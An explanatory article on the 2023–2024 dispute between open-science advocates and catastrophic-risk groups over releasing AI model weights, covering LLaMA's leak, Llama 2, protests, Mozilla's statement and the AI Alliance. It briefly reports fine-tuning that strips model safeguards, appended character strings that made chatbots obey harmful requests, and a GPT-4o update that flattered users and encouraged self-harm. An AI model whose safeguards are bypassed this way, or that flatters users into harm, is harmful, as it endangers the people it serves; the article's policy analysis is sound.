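# The split between open-science advocates and catastrophic-risk groups over open AI model weights, 2023–2024

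## What open weights are, and what the two sides had agreed on

In 2023 and 2024, people who had long worried about the power of artificial intelligence disagreed over whether developers should let anyone download the weights of powerful AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. One side argued that releasing weights freely makes AI safer, because many more people can examine it, and spreads power that a few companies would otherwise keep. The other side accepted the release of most models but expected some future ones to be too dangerous to release, since a release cannot be undone. Members of both sides had warned against a few companies controlling AI.

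The openness advocates were a mixed group of researchers, civil-society organisations and companies. Two rallying points appeared late in 2023. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness, and IBM and Meta set up the AI Alliance, a body of companies and universities. The best-known scientist on this side was Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, according to his Dartmouth biography. The advocates' aims overlapped but differed. Academics wanted models whose inner workings they could study, civil-society groups wanted a check on large companies, and Meta wanted to spread its own Llama models.

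The catastrophic-risk groups worried mainly about misuse of AI that could cause mass casualties and about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct them. These groups included the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer technology away from large-scale risks. Their most prominent scientist was Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Bengio and LeCun were old colleagues who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton.

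### Weights, fine-tuning and access

A language model uses a very long calculation to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights are the numbers in that calculation. The NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, explained in a 2024 report that training on many examples sets these numbers and thereby the model's behaviour. The weights are stored as files. The computing power needed to train a leading model is very expensive, but copying the files costs almost nothing.

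Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It takes far less skill and money than building a model from scratch, and people use it, for instance, to adapt a model to a language that was scarce in its original training data. The same procedure can remove a model's safeguards, such as its refusal to help with crimes. Users can sometimes trick a closed model too, but people who have the weights can change the model itself. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data defeats any safeguard, so a developer can at most make the work tedious.

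An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer also publishes the code and training data. "Open-source AI" is a stricter, disputed term that also requires freedom to use and modify the model, and usually access to code and information about the data. Many people in 2023 said "open source" when they meant open weights, so the term may mean only that in quotations from that year.

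A company that publishes only a model's weights delivers part of what the openness advocates wanted and nearly all of what the catastrophic-risk groups feared. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum in late 2023, Stella Biderman complained that even companies that still released their finished models had stopped disclosing essential details of training. She pointed out that with the training data, a writer can find out whether a model learned from her work, and a researcher can tell whether it is inventing something or repeating it. Weights alone do not settle such questions, but they are enough for someone who wants to remove a safeguard.

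The main alternative to release is structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights and lets people use or study the model through a controlled interface. OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 this way from 2020. Between these two options, a developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages over weeks or months and watch for trouble at each stage.

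Under structured access, a developer can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a model that turns out badly. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that August, which people now download more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If the company took the files down, every existing copy would still work. Developers of open-weight models also cannot guarantee that users will adopt their updates, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that Bengio chairs.

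The NTIA observed that people tend to run the largest models in commercial data centres, where a legal order is more likely to reach them than on a private computer. Releasing the weights of a giant model is therefore slightly less irreversible than releasing those of a small one. Hospitals and banks can also benefit from running their own copies, because they need not send confidential data to the developer.

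Neither side seriously disputed any of this. Bengio and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety signed the Casper paper, as did Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, whose institutions had argued for openness. The two sides also broadly agreed that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what closed models, web search and other existing tools already make possible. Mozilla, Meta and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security all urged the NTIA to use this standard, though they expected it to lead to different conclusions.

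### EleutherAI's case for release

The best record of how people thought before the sides formed comes from EleutherAI, the organisation that Biderman later led. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020, as EleutherAI's own history relates, on the chat platform Discord. They wanted to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a paper without publishing the weights. Most of the early members were programmers and hobbyists from outside academic machine learning. They released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, in early 2022. ("Parameters" is another word for the learned numbers, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.)

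These volunteers also took catastrophe seriously. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write that the community had discussed AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from the start. By contrast, they saw little or no attention to existential risk in two other open projects, BigScience and LAION. In 2021, a member of EleutherAI could hold most of the views that would later divide the field.

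Others asked whether the project was safe. Early on, VentureBeat quoted Leahy as wanting academics to have such models "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs". By July 2021, InfoQ had reported a fuller reply that Leahy posted on EleutherAI's blog. The post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, opens by saying that AI safety is one of the most important problems to work on, if not the most important, and then gives three reasons for release.

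The first is that safety research needs the weights. EleutherAI thought it quite possible that the first transformative AI would be a scaled-up version of the language models of the day, with no new scientific ideas. If so, those were the right models to study. Researchers needed large models because some abilities appear only in them, and they needed more than an interface because research on a model's inner workings requires the model itself. GPT-3 had existed for a year without disaster, so models of its size were evidently not world-ending, and there was time to do the research before models became dangerous.

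This is a good argument for giving weights to researchers but a weaker one for giving them to everybody, since vetted access might serve much of the same research. EleutherAI's answer was its concern for "low-resource" researchers, who are the least likely to pass a company's vetting. GPT-3's quiet year is also weak evidence of what people would do with the weights, because OpenAI had kept the model behind an interface.

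EleutherAI then claimed that OpenAI had done more than 99 per cent of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, which showed that the method was simple and that it worked. Scaling laws, the observed patterns by which models improve with more computing power and data, implied that anyone with money could follow. OpenAI itself put its lead over imitators at about six months, and EleutherAI could already list comparable efforts such as PanGu-α and Wudao 2.0 in China and HyperCLOVA in South Korea. EleutherAI also guessed that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors probably cause more than 99 per cent of the harm. It argued that these actors could get the technology anyway, so withholding it would only hamper everyone else.

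Neither of the two 99 per cent figures is based on data. The group's own progress also somewhat weakens its argument. It wrote that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, just about anyone could, yet the largest model it had managed by early 2022 was roughly a ninth the size of GPT-3. Rich companies could copy GPT-3 quickly, but the group's conclusion holds only if the most dangerous actors are also rich. If they include a few people with a grievance and no money, free weights would give those people exactly what they lack. This became one of the points on which people disagreed.

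EleutherAI's third reason was that secrecy does not provide security. In 2021, people mostly feared floods of machine-written propaganda. EleutherAI replied that the real problem was society's weak defences against falsehood, which withholding language models would not strengthen. It called the alarm something close to "security theatre", in which large companies give up little by putting their models behind a paid interface and claim credit for safety, while troll farms and social-media algorithms carry on. It compared the situation to that of Photoshop, which nobody banned, and which people adapted to by learning that pictures can be faked.

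This is a persuasive reply about propaganda. How far it applies to other risks depends on whether the public can learn a defence in time. People can become warier of text, much as they did of photographs, but wariness does not protect anyone from a new pathogen. The post did not discuss weapons of that kind.

The first argument ends with an exception. EleutherAI would not release a vastly larger model, "say one quadrillion parameters", because "no one could know what such a system might be capable of". A quadrillion is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI offered no way of telling which models to release and which to withhold, which is a serious omission. Even so, the most committed releasers of 2021 treated release as a judgement about a particular model. They would refuse in the extreme case because they couldn't know what the model could do, and catastrophic-risk groups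 gave much the same reason in 2023 for refusing in less extreme cases. Phang and colleagues repeated the reservation in 2022 under the heading "Not Everything Should Be Public". Leahy later campaigned against the development of superintelligence.

### Shared warnings about concentrated power

Some of the people who later disagreed over open weights had earlier signed the same declarations. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), lists LeCun, Bengio and Hinton among its signatories. Galef (2015) announced the letter that January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The signers asked for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and did not address who should own it.

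The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference in California, went further. At least 90 per cent of the participants supported each of the 23 principles, according to the Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). One principle is that developers should plan for catastrophic and existential risks. Others are that AI should empower as many people as possible, and that superintelligence should serve all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Bengio signed, and argued that a more equal society would reduce the danger of malicious or careless use. LeCun does not appear in the Institute's account of the meeting, so the firm evidence of what he agreed to is the 2015 letter. None of the 23 principles settles whether developers should publish their models.

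Two petitions from late March 2023 show how close the sides still were, and where they were starting to disagree. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. More than 31,000 people signed. Much of the letter concerned AI systems that nobody can understand or control, but it also objected on democratic grounds to letting "unelected tech leaders" decide whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. In an accompanying explanation the Future of Life Institute stressed that the demand applied to "a very small pool of actors". The signers included Bengio and, according to The Decoder, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, the company behind the freely downloadable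 image generator Stable Diffusion. The letter's only request concerning weights was a brief one for systems "to track model leaks". Meta's first Llama model had leaked onto the internet earlier that month.

LAION replied within a week. The German non-profit is best known for the dataset behind Stable Diffusion (Open Future, *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission*, 2023). In *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) warned that schools, governments and nations were coming to depend on a few corporations with little public accountability. They proposed a publicly funded computing facility modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with at least 100,000 of the best AI chips and oversight by democratically elected institutions. It would publish its models and open the training data to researchers. They called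 a pause "understandable but untenable" because companies and states would continue in secret while public researchers lost their chance to check the work. The petition drew 3,627 signatures on openPetition (*Securing Our Digital Future*, 2023).

LAION also did not want everything done in the open. In their petition, Schuhmann and colleagues proposed safety laboratories where recognised experts would do high-risk work under graded security levels, like those of biological laboratories. They wanted the results of the safety research made public, but did not say what the facility should do with a model that its own experts judged too dangerous to publish.

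Bengio wanted something similar. In Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Kate Crawford discuss the urgent need to regulate AI*, an account of a 2023 conversation, he regretted that AI was losing a good part of its open-science culture. He wanted governments to create "something like a CERN of AI", so that progress would not belong to "just a couple of companies". That summer, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he warned that safety policies must not "magnify an already unfair concentration of power". But he also argued for limiting access to large general-purpose systems that someone could turn into weapons, and for keeping their code and weights private, ideally with neutral international organisations. LAION and Bengio both wanted a CERN for AI, but they disagreed over whether it should ever release its most powerful systems.

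Part of Bengio's reason was a calculation that broke the risk into four probabilities: that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI, that someone would then order such a system to do something catastrophic, that someone would make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and that existing defences would hold. The second and third depend on how many people have access, and he estimated that cutting access a thousandfold would cut the whole risk by almost as much. An openness advocate could accept this reasoning but choose quite different probabilities, especially for whether the defences would hold.

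The two sides also worked together despite their disagreement. Biderman told the Senate forum that EleutherAI, LAION and Bengio's institute, Mila, jointly held the only major grant for advancing AI on the US government's largest supercomputer.

It would be a mistake to read too much into the shared declarations. Almost anyone will sign a sentence about benefiting all humanity, and signing requires no hard choice until two of the things it promises conflict. Open weights created such a conflict. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), releasing the weights of some models "might enable acute forms of misuse," while withholding the weights of others might concentrate a great deal of power. People who fear both outcomes can still choose differently, because they rank them differently or disagree about how likely each one is and what would prevent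 it. This leaves open whether the openness advocates and the catastrophic-risk groups wanted different things, or wanted much the same things and disagreed about the facts and the means.

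## How the disagreement became public in 2023

In 2023 Meta released two generations of models within five months, the first to researchers and the second to almost anyone. People who had signed the same declarations began to argue in public about whether Meta should have released the models.

### LLaMA and Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) justifies the release on the grounds that few researchers could afford to train or run large models, so few could study why such models produced biased, toxic or false text. Meta licensed the weights only for non-commercial research and considered applications one at a time to "prevent misuse".

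The precaution lasted about a week, until someone posted the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March (Computing, *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*). After that, anyone could download them. In Fortune's technology newsletter, Guzman (2023) cited Vice's observation that this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta said it would continue its open research.

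The leak weakens the case for giving weights only to vetted researchers. Meta eventually received more than 100,000 requests for the model, and one leaked copy was enough to make it public.

Some people already strongly opposed open release. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, called open-sourcing "just sheer catastrophe" in a 2023 interview quoted in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more measured. In an April 2023 interview reported in O'Brien's *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (2023), he admitted that companies had commercial reasons to keep their models closed. His longer-term worry was a system too capable to publish, such as an AI that had learned how to start its own biological laboratory.

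Politicians became involved on 6 June, when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (full letter in Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The senators agreed with openness advocates that outsiders with the full model could find and fix flaws, and that centralising the technology "threatens to further entrench incumbent tech firms". But they thought Meta should have foreseen the leak and had done no serious risk assessment. As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. They asked whether Meta had considered offering researchers an interface instead, and whether it had any rule for deciding that a model should stay private.

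The senators listed fraud, spam, malware and harassment, which are serious but not catastrophic harms, and the openness advocates addressed harms of that scale in their replies. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that he supported the release "in this instance". The largest LLaMA model was much smaller than the best closed models and not dramatically bigger than EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, and an institute in the United Arab Emirates had since published a better one. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building open models, said spammers had cheaper ways to write spam. Both men were judging how much risk the release added to what already existed, and they were probably right about LLaMA. Their reasoning does not settle whether Meta should publish a model that can do something no existing tool can.

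Meta answered the letter six weeks later, on 18 July, by releasing Llama 2, weights included, free for research and commercial use, with Microsoft as its "preferred partner". Meta (2023) argued that openness was also safer, because many developers could test the models and find problems quickly. The *Llama 2* (2023) paper adds that open release spreads expertise and spares small businesses the cost of training a model. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023), the company said that open models could benefit everyone, "not just a handful of big companies". Meta, itself one of the world's largest companies, kept some control through a licence that restricted use by large commercial competitors.

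Alongside the release, Meta (2023) published about a hundred names under the title *Statement of Support for Meta's Open Approach to Today's AI*. Many signatories were academics, and a few came from digital-rights groups in Africa, but investors and executives dominated the list. Seven came from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and three from the start-up funder Y Combinator. Meta used the word "today's" repeatedly that July, including in this title, and signing did not commit anyone to supporting the release of every future model.

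By then the openness advocates had a specific proposal to oppose. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested to the Senate that developers should need a licence for the most powerful models. In July, a group of academics and company researchers, led in part by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, published a paper that discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. A source at Anthropic, one of the safety-minded companies, told TIME that the company had kept its name off the paper because it thought the focus on licensing was premature. In August, TIME described an "unlikely coalition" of Meta, progressives, libertarians and old-fashioned liberals on the open side, opposed by several leading AI companies and members of the national-security community.

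### The protest outside Meta's office

On 19 September, LeCun told the US Senate's intelligence committee that he favoured the free exchange of ideas, code and "trained models", according to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*. On the same day, the activist Holly Elmore posted a call to demonstrate against his employer, Meta. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (2023), she asked the company to stop publishing weights. She argued that anyone who has the weights can remove the safety measures, and that Meta's later models would be more dangerous. The same month, the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which made a much fuller case for withholding some weights.

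The protesters gathered outside Meta's San Francisco building on 29 September. They called for "responsible release" in their press notice, which survives as insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). Elmore had timed the protest for the end of the working day so they could talk to employees on their way home, and she had said that even a dozen people would be a success if journalists noticed. IEEE Spectrum covered the protest. beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI* reproduces part of that report, which set the protesters' complaint against the view that only an open approach can make AI trustworthy.

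Most of the people who commented online under the call for the protest shared Elmore's fears, but some disagreed with her about Meta. A commenter called Richard objected to her claim that Meta's existing models were "fundamentally unsafe". He expected the Llama models released so far to do significantly more good than harm, for the usual reasons that open-source software does. He wanted the protesters to object instead to Meta's policy of releasing weights, because of what later models might be able to do. He feared that people would otherwise remember the false alarms in five or ten years and ignore the real ones. Elmore replied that the models were unsafe now for some purposes and would be more unsafe later. Another commenter thought Meta was the wrong target, since three other companies were racing harder towards very powerful AI while talking about safety.

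Richard's position was close to Meta's. Meta defended the release of "today's" models, and Richard did not object to it. They disagreed about what should happen once models became more capable, and Meta had not yet said at what point, if any, it would stop releasing them. Elmore's original post complained that Llama 2 was not truly open source. She removed that sentence after several readers found it baffling in a protest against openness.

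Later protests had a different focus. In March 2026, nearly 200 people marched through San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to demand a pause in the development of advanced AI, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026).

### LeCun, Hinton and Bengio

The scientists' argument peaked in the last week of October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Hinton and Bengio had joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, then told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open source. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023)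 collects the replies. Hinton pointed out that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which was hard to reconcile with a conspiracy of large technology companies.

In a long post on X (formerly Twitter), which DailyAI dates to 29 October, LeCun had already accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of trying to capture their regulators so that the rules would serve their own interests. He told Hinton, Bengio and others who shared their fears that they were giving these lobbyists ammunition. If the campaign succeeded, he wrote, a small number of companies would control AI, an outcome he described as "what you and I would identify as a catastrophe" in a passage reproduced in the online discussion thread *Regulate Us!*.

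LeCun wrote "you and I," assuming that Hinton and Bengio feared concentrated power as he did, and told them they were bringing it about by mistake. This was a fair reading of Bengio, who had warned that summer against safety policies that would make concentration worse. LeCun said the prospect of a few American and Chinese companies controlling AI platforms kept him up at night, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. Bengio used the same phrase in the Globe and Mail, writing that the major risks of AI were keeping him up at night, especially when he thought of his grandson.

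LeCun disagreed sharply with Hinton and Bengio about the facts. He called the doomsday scenarios "preposterous" and thought that people could build AI systems whose objectives and guardrails kept them under control. Hinton and Bengio thought nobody yet knew how to do that. Restricting open models would concentrate power for no benefit if LeCun was right, but might be worth a great deal of concentration if Hinton and Bengio were. The argument that a few companies should not control AI could not settle the dispute on its own.

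LeCun also claimed that the vast majority of academics favoured open research and that his opponents were rare exceptions. He cited no survey, and general support for openness is weak evidence of what academics think about the hard cases. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* notes that AI experts were split when a later poll asked whether to ban future open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction.

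The exchange was personal at times but did not become a feud. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, LeCun wrote that he had not used the word "lying" and that some technology leaders were genuinely worried, though wrong. He disliked their belief that they could be trusted with AI and "the populace" could not. Hinton was blunter in disputing the idea that openness brings safety. His retort, which gave Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* its title, compared the weights of a dangerous model to a weapon that does not become safer when everybody owns one. LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio and wrote that people could disagree about important things and stay good friends.

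Another group criticized both the companies and the people warning of catastrophe. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and chief adviser to the AI Now Institute, called the belief in an existential threat a "quasi-religious ideology" that large technology companies were using to protect their position. She and others who agreed wanted more attention paid to existing harms, such as lost jobs and the use of copyrighted work without payment. This set them apart from LeCun, who spoke for a company they also distrusted, although for a short time both could sign the same letter.

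### Mozilla's statement and the Bletchley summit

Mozilla published that letter, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, in the week of the summit. It is fewer than 400 words long, and people on both sides have attributed claims to it that it does not make.

The signatories called for "openness, transparency, and broad access" as a global priority. They conceded that openly available models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but said the same was true of proprietary technology. They added that experience had shown "time and time again" that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. This last claim is the weakest step in the argument. The signatories were presumably thinking of ordinary software, where someone who finds a flaw can report it and the developer can send out a fix. That does not work for weights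 that people have already downloaded, and the signatories did not discuss the difference.

The signatories' most quoted sentence calls it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight, proprietary control of the most important models is "the only path" to protection from society-wide harm. The word "only" makes the sentence much easier to sign, because a person could agree with it and still think that developers should withhold a few exceptionally dangerous models. Bengio, who preferred international custody, was not defending proprietary control as the only path.

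The signatories gave three purposes for openness: to let independent researchers study the capabilities and risks of AI, to help regulators and the public hold developers to account, and to make it easier for newcomers to build AI responsibly. Research and accountability do not always require public weights, since researchers can sometimes work through an interface and regulators can use legal powers to inspect a model. Helping newcomers is harder without public weights, because a small company that must rent a model from a large one remains dependent on that company.

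Near the end, the signatories admitted that they held "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". Elmore and the Centre for the Governance of AI had challenged Meta on this same question. The signatories agreed on a direction but did not set a rule for releasing models. They did not ask for a particular law, mention weights or loss of control, or name any model that anyone should or should not publish.

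The first signatories listed are Camille François of Columbia University and Mark Surman, Mozilla's president. Amba Kak of AI Now and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, both persistent critics of large technology companies, are listed near LeCun and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, and Anjney Midha of a16z appear lower down. The list also includes civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now, EleutherAI's Biderman, several people from LAION, and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan. Two researchers from Bengio's institute, Irina Rish and Blake Richards, signed as well.

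Only two of the first 82 signatories of Mozilla's letter, Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face and the investor John Borthwick, had also signed Meta's July statement backing Llama 2. Mozilla had therefore brought in many people who wanted openness as a check on companies like Meta. The letter eventually gathered 1,821 signatures.

Surman and François explained their position on 7 November in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI*, presenting it as a path between boundless optimism and existential fear. They wrote that open source was "neither a silver bullet nor a danger" and that companies could twist it to consolidate power further. They also saw "a major threat" in people who used the fear of existential risk to propose measures that would shut down open-source AI. They wanted "new approaches focused on responsible release" instead. The protesters outside Meta's office had also demanded "responsible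 release", by which they meant that Meta should keep its weights private. Surman and François did not say what they meant by the phrase, so its use by both sides obscured their disagreement.

Their post was lukewarm about the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. They thought it had relied too much on companies regulating themselves. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), civil-society groups and AI experts who had attended the summit urged governments to deal first with the harms AI was already doing to people's rights and daily lives, rather than focusing narrowly on the most advanced, or "frontier", models.

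Both sides nevertheless took part in the summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Meta and Mistral with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among the companies that agreed to work with governments on testing the next generation of models. They accepted that models should be tested for dangerous capabilities before and after deployment. Britain also set up its AI Safety Institute to carry out such tests.

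The agreed text does not mention open weights, although testing open models could prevent harm only if it happened before release. Meta and Mistral had accepted testing, which both sides wanted, without agreeing to keep a model closed if the results were bad. In his executive order of 30 October, President Biden had also postponed the question by requesting a study of models with widely available weights.

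### The AI Alliance

On 5 December IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance. The launch announcement lists 57 founding members and collaborators. About 25 are companies, including AMD, Intel, Dell, Oracle, Sony, Hugging Face and Stability AI. Another 18 are universities, including Yale, Cornell, Imperial College London and the University of Tokyo. The rest include CERN, NASA, the US National Science Foundation and the Cleveland Clinic. The list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft, which had already formed their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But Microsoft had been Meta's preferred partner for Llama 2 less than five months earlier, so companies were not neatly divided into open and closed camps.

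The Alliance had six aims. It would produce tests and tools for responsible AI, including a catalogue of vetted safety tools, and support open models in many languages and for scientific work. It would encourage a wider range of AI chips, train people and support academic research, inform the public and policymakers, and promote open development through events and other projects. The founders did not define "open". Sriram Raghavan, a vice-president at IBM Research, told Lazzaro that a working group would explore what the term should mean, perhaps by setting out several levels of openness (*Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, 2023).

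The main reason to call it a safety coalition is its first aim. Shared tests and tools would help every developer, and Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, said they would be useful "whether models are shared openly or not". However, none of the six aims requires members to test a model before release or to withhold one that fails, which is less than the companies at Bletchley had promised a month earlier.

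The Alliance looks more convincing as a research coalition. Universities and public laboratories had long depended on shared code and data, and few could train a large model alone. The National Science Foundation wanted the Alliance's tools for a programme that gives American scientists computing power and other resources for AI. The Abdus Salam International Centre for Theoretical Physics, which works with scientists around the world, wanted them to have the latest models regardless of borders. In *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, IBM's research director, Darío Gil, gave Weiss (2023) the example of an open model that IBM and NASA had built from satellite data, which could help track deforestation or predict harvests. He said IBM had also committed about $100 million to AI research at universities over five years.

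The companies still had good commercial reasons to join. Weiss said the Alliance seemed intended to challenge OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. When Gil complained that discussion of AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions", Weiss asked which ones, and Gil replied, "You know who." The aim of encouraging more kinds of AI chip suited AMD, Intel and Cerebras, which compete with Nvidia, the dominant supplier, which had also not joined. Meta stood to gain from outside developers' free improvements to its models. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want Llama to become a standard platform for AI applications, as Google's Android had for smartphones. Lazzaro cited researchers who had called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest", and wondered whether the Alliance would serve companies that were already powerful.

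The Alliance is best described as a commercial coalition with a large and sincere research membership, for which safety was one project among several. The commercial motive does not make the arguments for openness wrong, any more than OpenAI's revenue makes its safety worries false, but it does affect how long a company can be expected to keep its position. The programmer Simon Willison recorded that when Meta announced Muse Spark in 2026, its first new model in about a year, it did not publish the weights, though a university that had joined the Alliance because its scientists needed models to study still needed them.

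Critics responded to the launch at once, but their concerns differed. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, told O'Brien that open source was "really great" for most technology but that AI was different. He cited the film *Oppenheimer* as a reminder that scientists sometimes have to think twice about sharing a discovery. The danger he named for existing models was election disinformation, not human extinction. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a long-standing critic of Meta's social networks, called it "completely irresponsible" to deploy such models while there were "no guardrails in place right now". Carlton opposed the release of weights out of distrust of Meta, which had also led AI Now's Kak to sign a letter for openness. However, Carlton's objection applied only while guardrails were missing, and a government or a company could try to provide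 them.

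## The case for releasing model weights

The openness advocates published their most careful case in February 2024, after both coalitions had formed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) discusses each benefit of open weights and qualifies almost all of them. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other people build applications on.) Most of the 25 co-authors were academics, but they also included Biderman, Meta's Pineau and employees of Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla's AI company.

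Kapoor and colleagues judge the dangers by marginal risk, but they treat the benefits as a subject in their own right.

### Research and outside scrutiny

Outsiders often find flaws that a developer's own staff have missed. Kapoor and colleagues argue that public weights let researchers, auditors and journalists examine a model more deeply, and that this matters most for people whom developers tend to overlook. Among other studies, they cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 test of commercial face-analysis programs, which made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The test shows the value of outside scrutiny, but it is weak support for releasing weights because Buolamwini and Gebru ran it without access to them.

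Surman (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to the US Senate, cites research that used open models to develop a way of testing safety filters and also exposed weaknesses in popular closed chatbots. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the same research. Having the weights of Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 let the researchers compute strings of characters that, when added to the end of a harmful request, made a model obey it. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Surman counts this as a benefit of openness, while the Centre counts it as a danger. Both have a point, since the discovery helps on balance only if companies fix the weakness before many attackers use it.

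Biderman was more combative. She told the senators that the filters on commercial models did much more to make the models look safe than to make them safe, and that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested the models' limits. This is a serious objection to structured access, because researchers who work through a company's interface depend on the goodwill of a company that their findings may embarrass.

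The Centre's paper concedes that evaluators must be able to fine-tune a model, because some dangerous behaviour appears only after someone has modified it. The paper proposes special research interfaces that allow this, and auditors chosen by someone other than the developer. These arrangements would meet much of Biderman's complaint if they existed and worked, but in 2023 they were mostly proposals, whereas anyone could download Llama 2.

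Scientists also need models to stay the same, but companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. Safety filters can block legitimate work too. Kapoor and colleagues mention a study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have refused to produce. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model arrives at its answers, needs the weights, as EleutherAI argued in 2021.

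Biderman's own example was Minerva, a mathematical language model that Google developed in 2022 but did not release, so mathematicians could not use it. Some academics helped Google build another model, Baldur, on top of Minerva, but lost access when the project ended. When Biderman told a workshop that EleutherAI was reproducing Minerva, a dozen academics thanked her afterwards. Most mathematicians would have been content with a decent interface, so Minerva mainly shows the harm of giving no access. Baldur is stronger evidence for releasing weights, because the academics could have kept using a downloaded copy after the project ended.

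Researchers who have a model's weights but not its training data can do only some of this work. To learn whether a model amplifies the prejudice in its training data or merely repeats it, they have to compare the model with the data. A good test score also means little if the test questions were in the training data. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that few developers of open models publish their data.

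That was still true in October 2026. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large 3 as models with public weights but private data and training methods. Models for which all three are public, or nearly so, include OLMo from the research institute Ai2, EleutherAI's Pythia and the Swiss model Apertus. Developers withhold training data partly for legal reasons. The data often contain copyrighted or personal material, and publishing them makes it easy for anyone to find grounds for a lawsuit. Biderman had told the Senate that every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to be more open but held back because the law was unclear.

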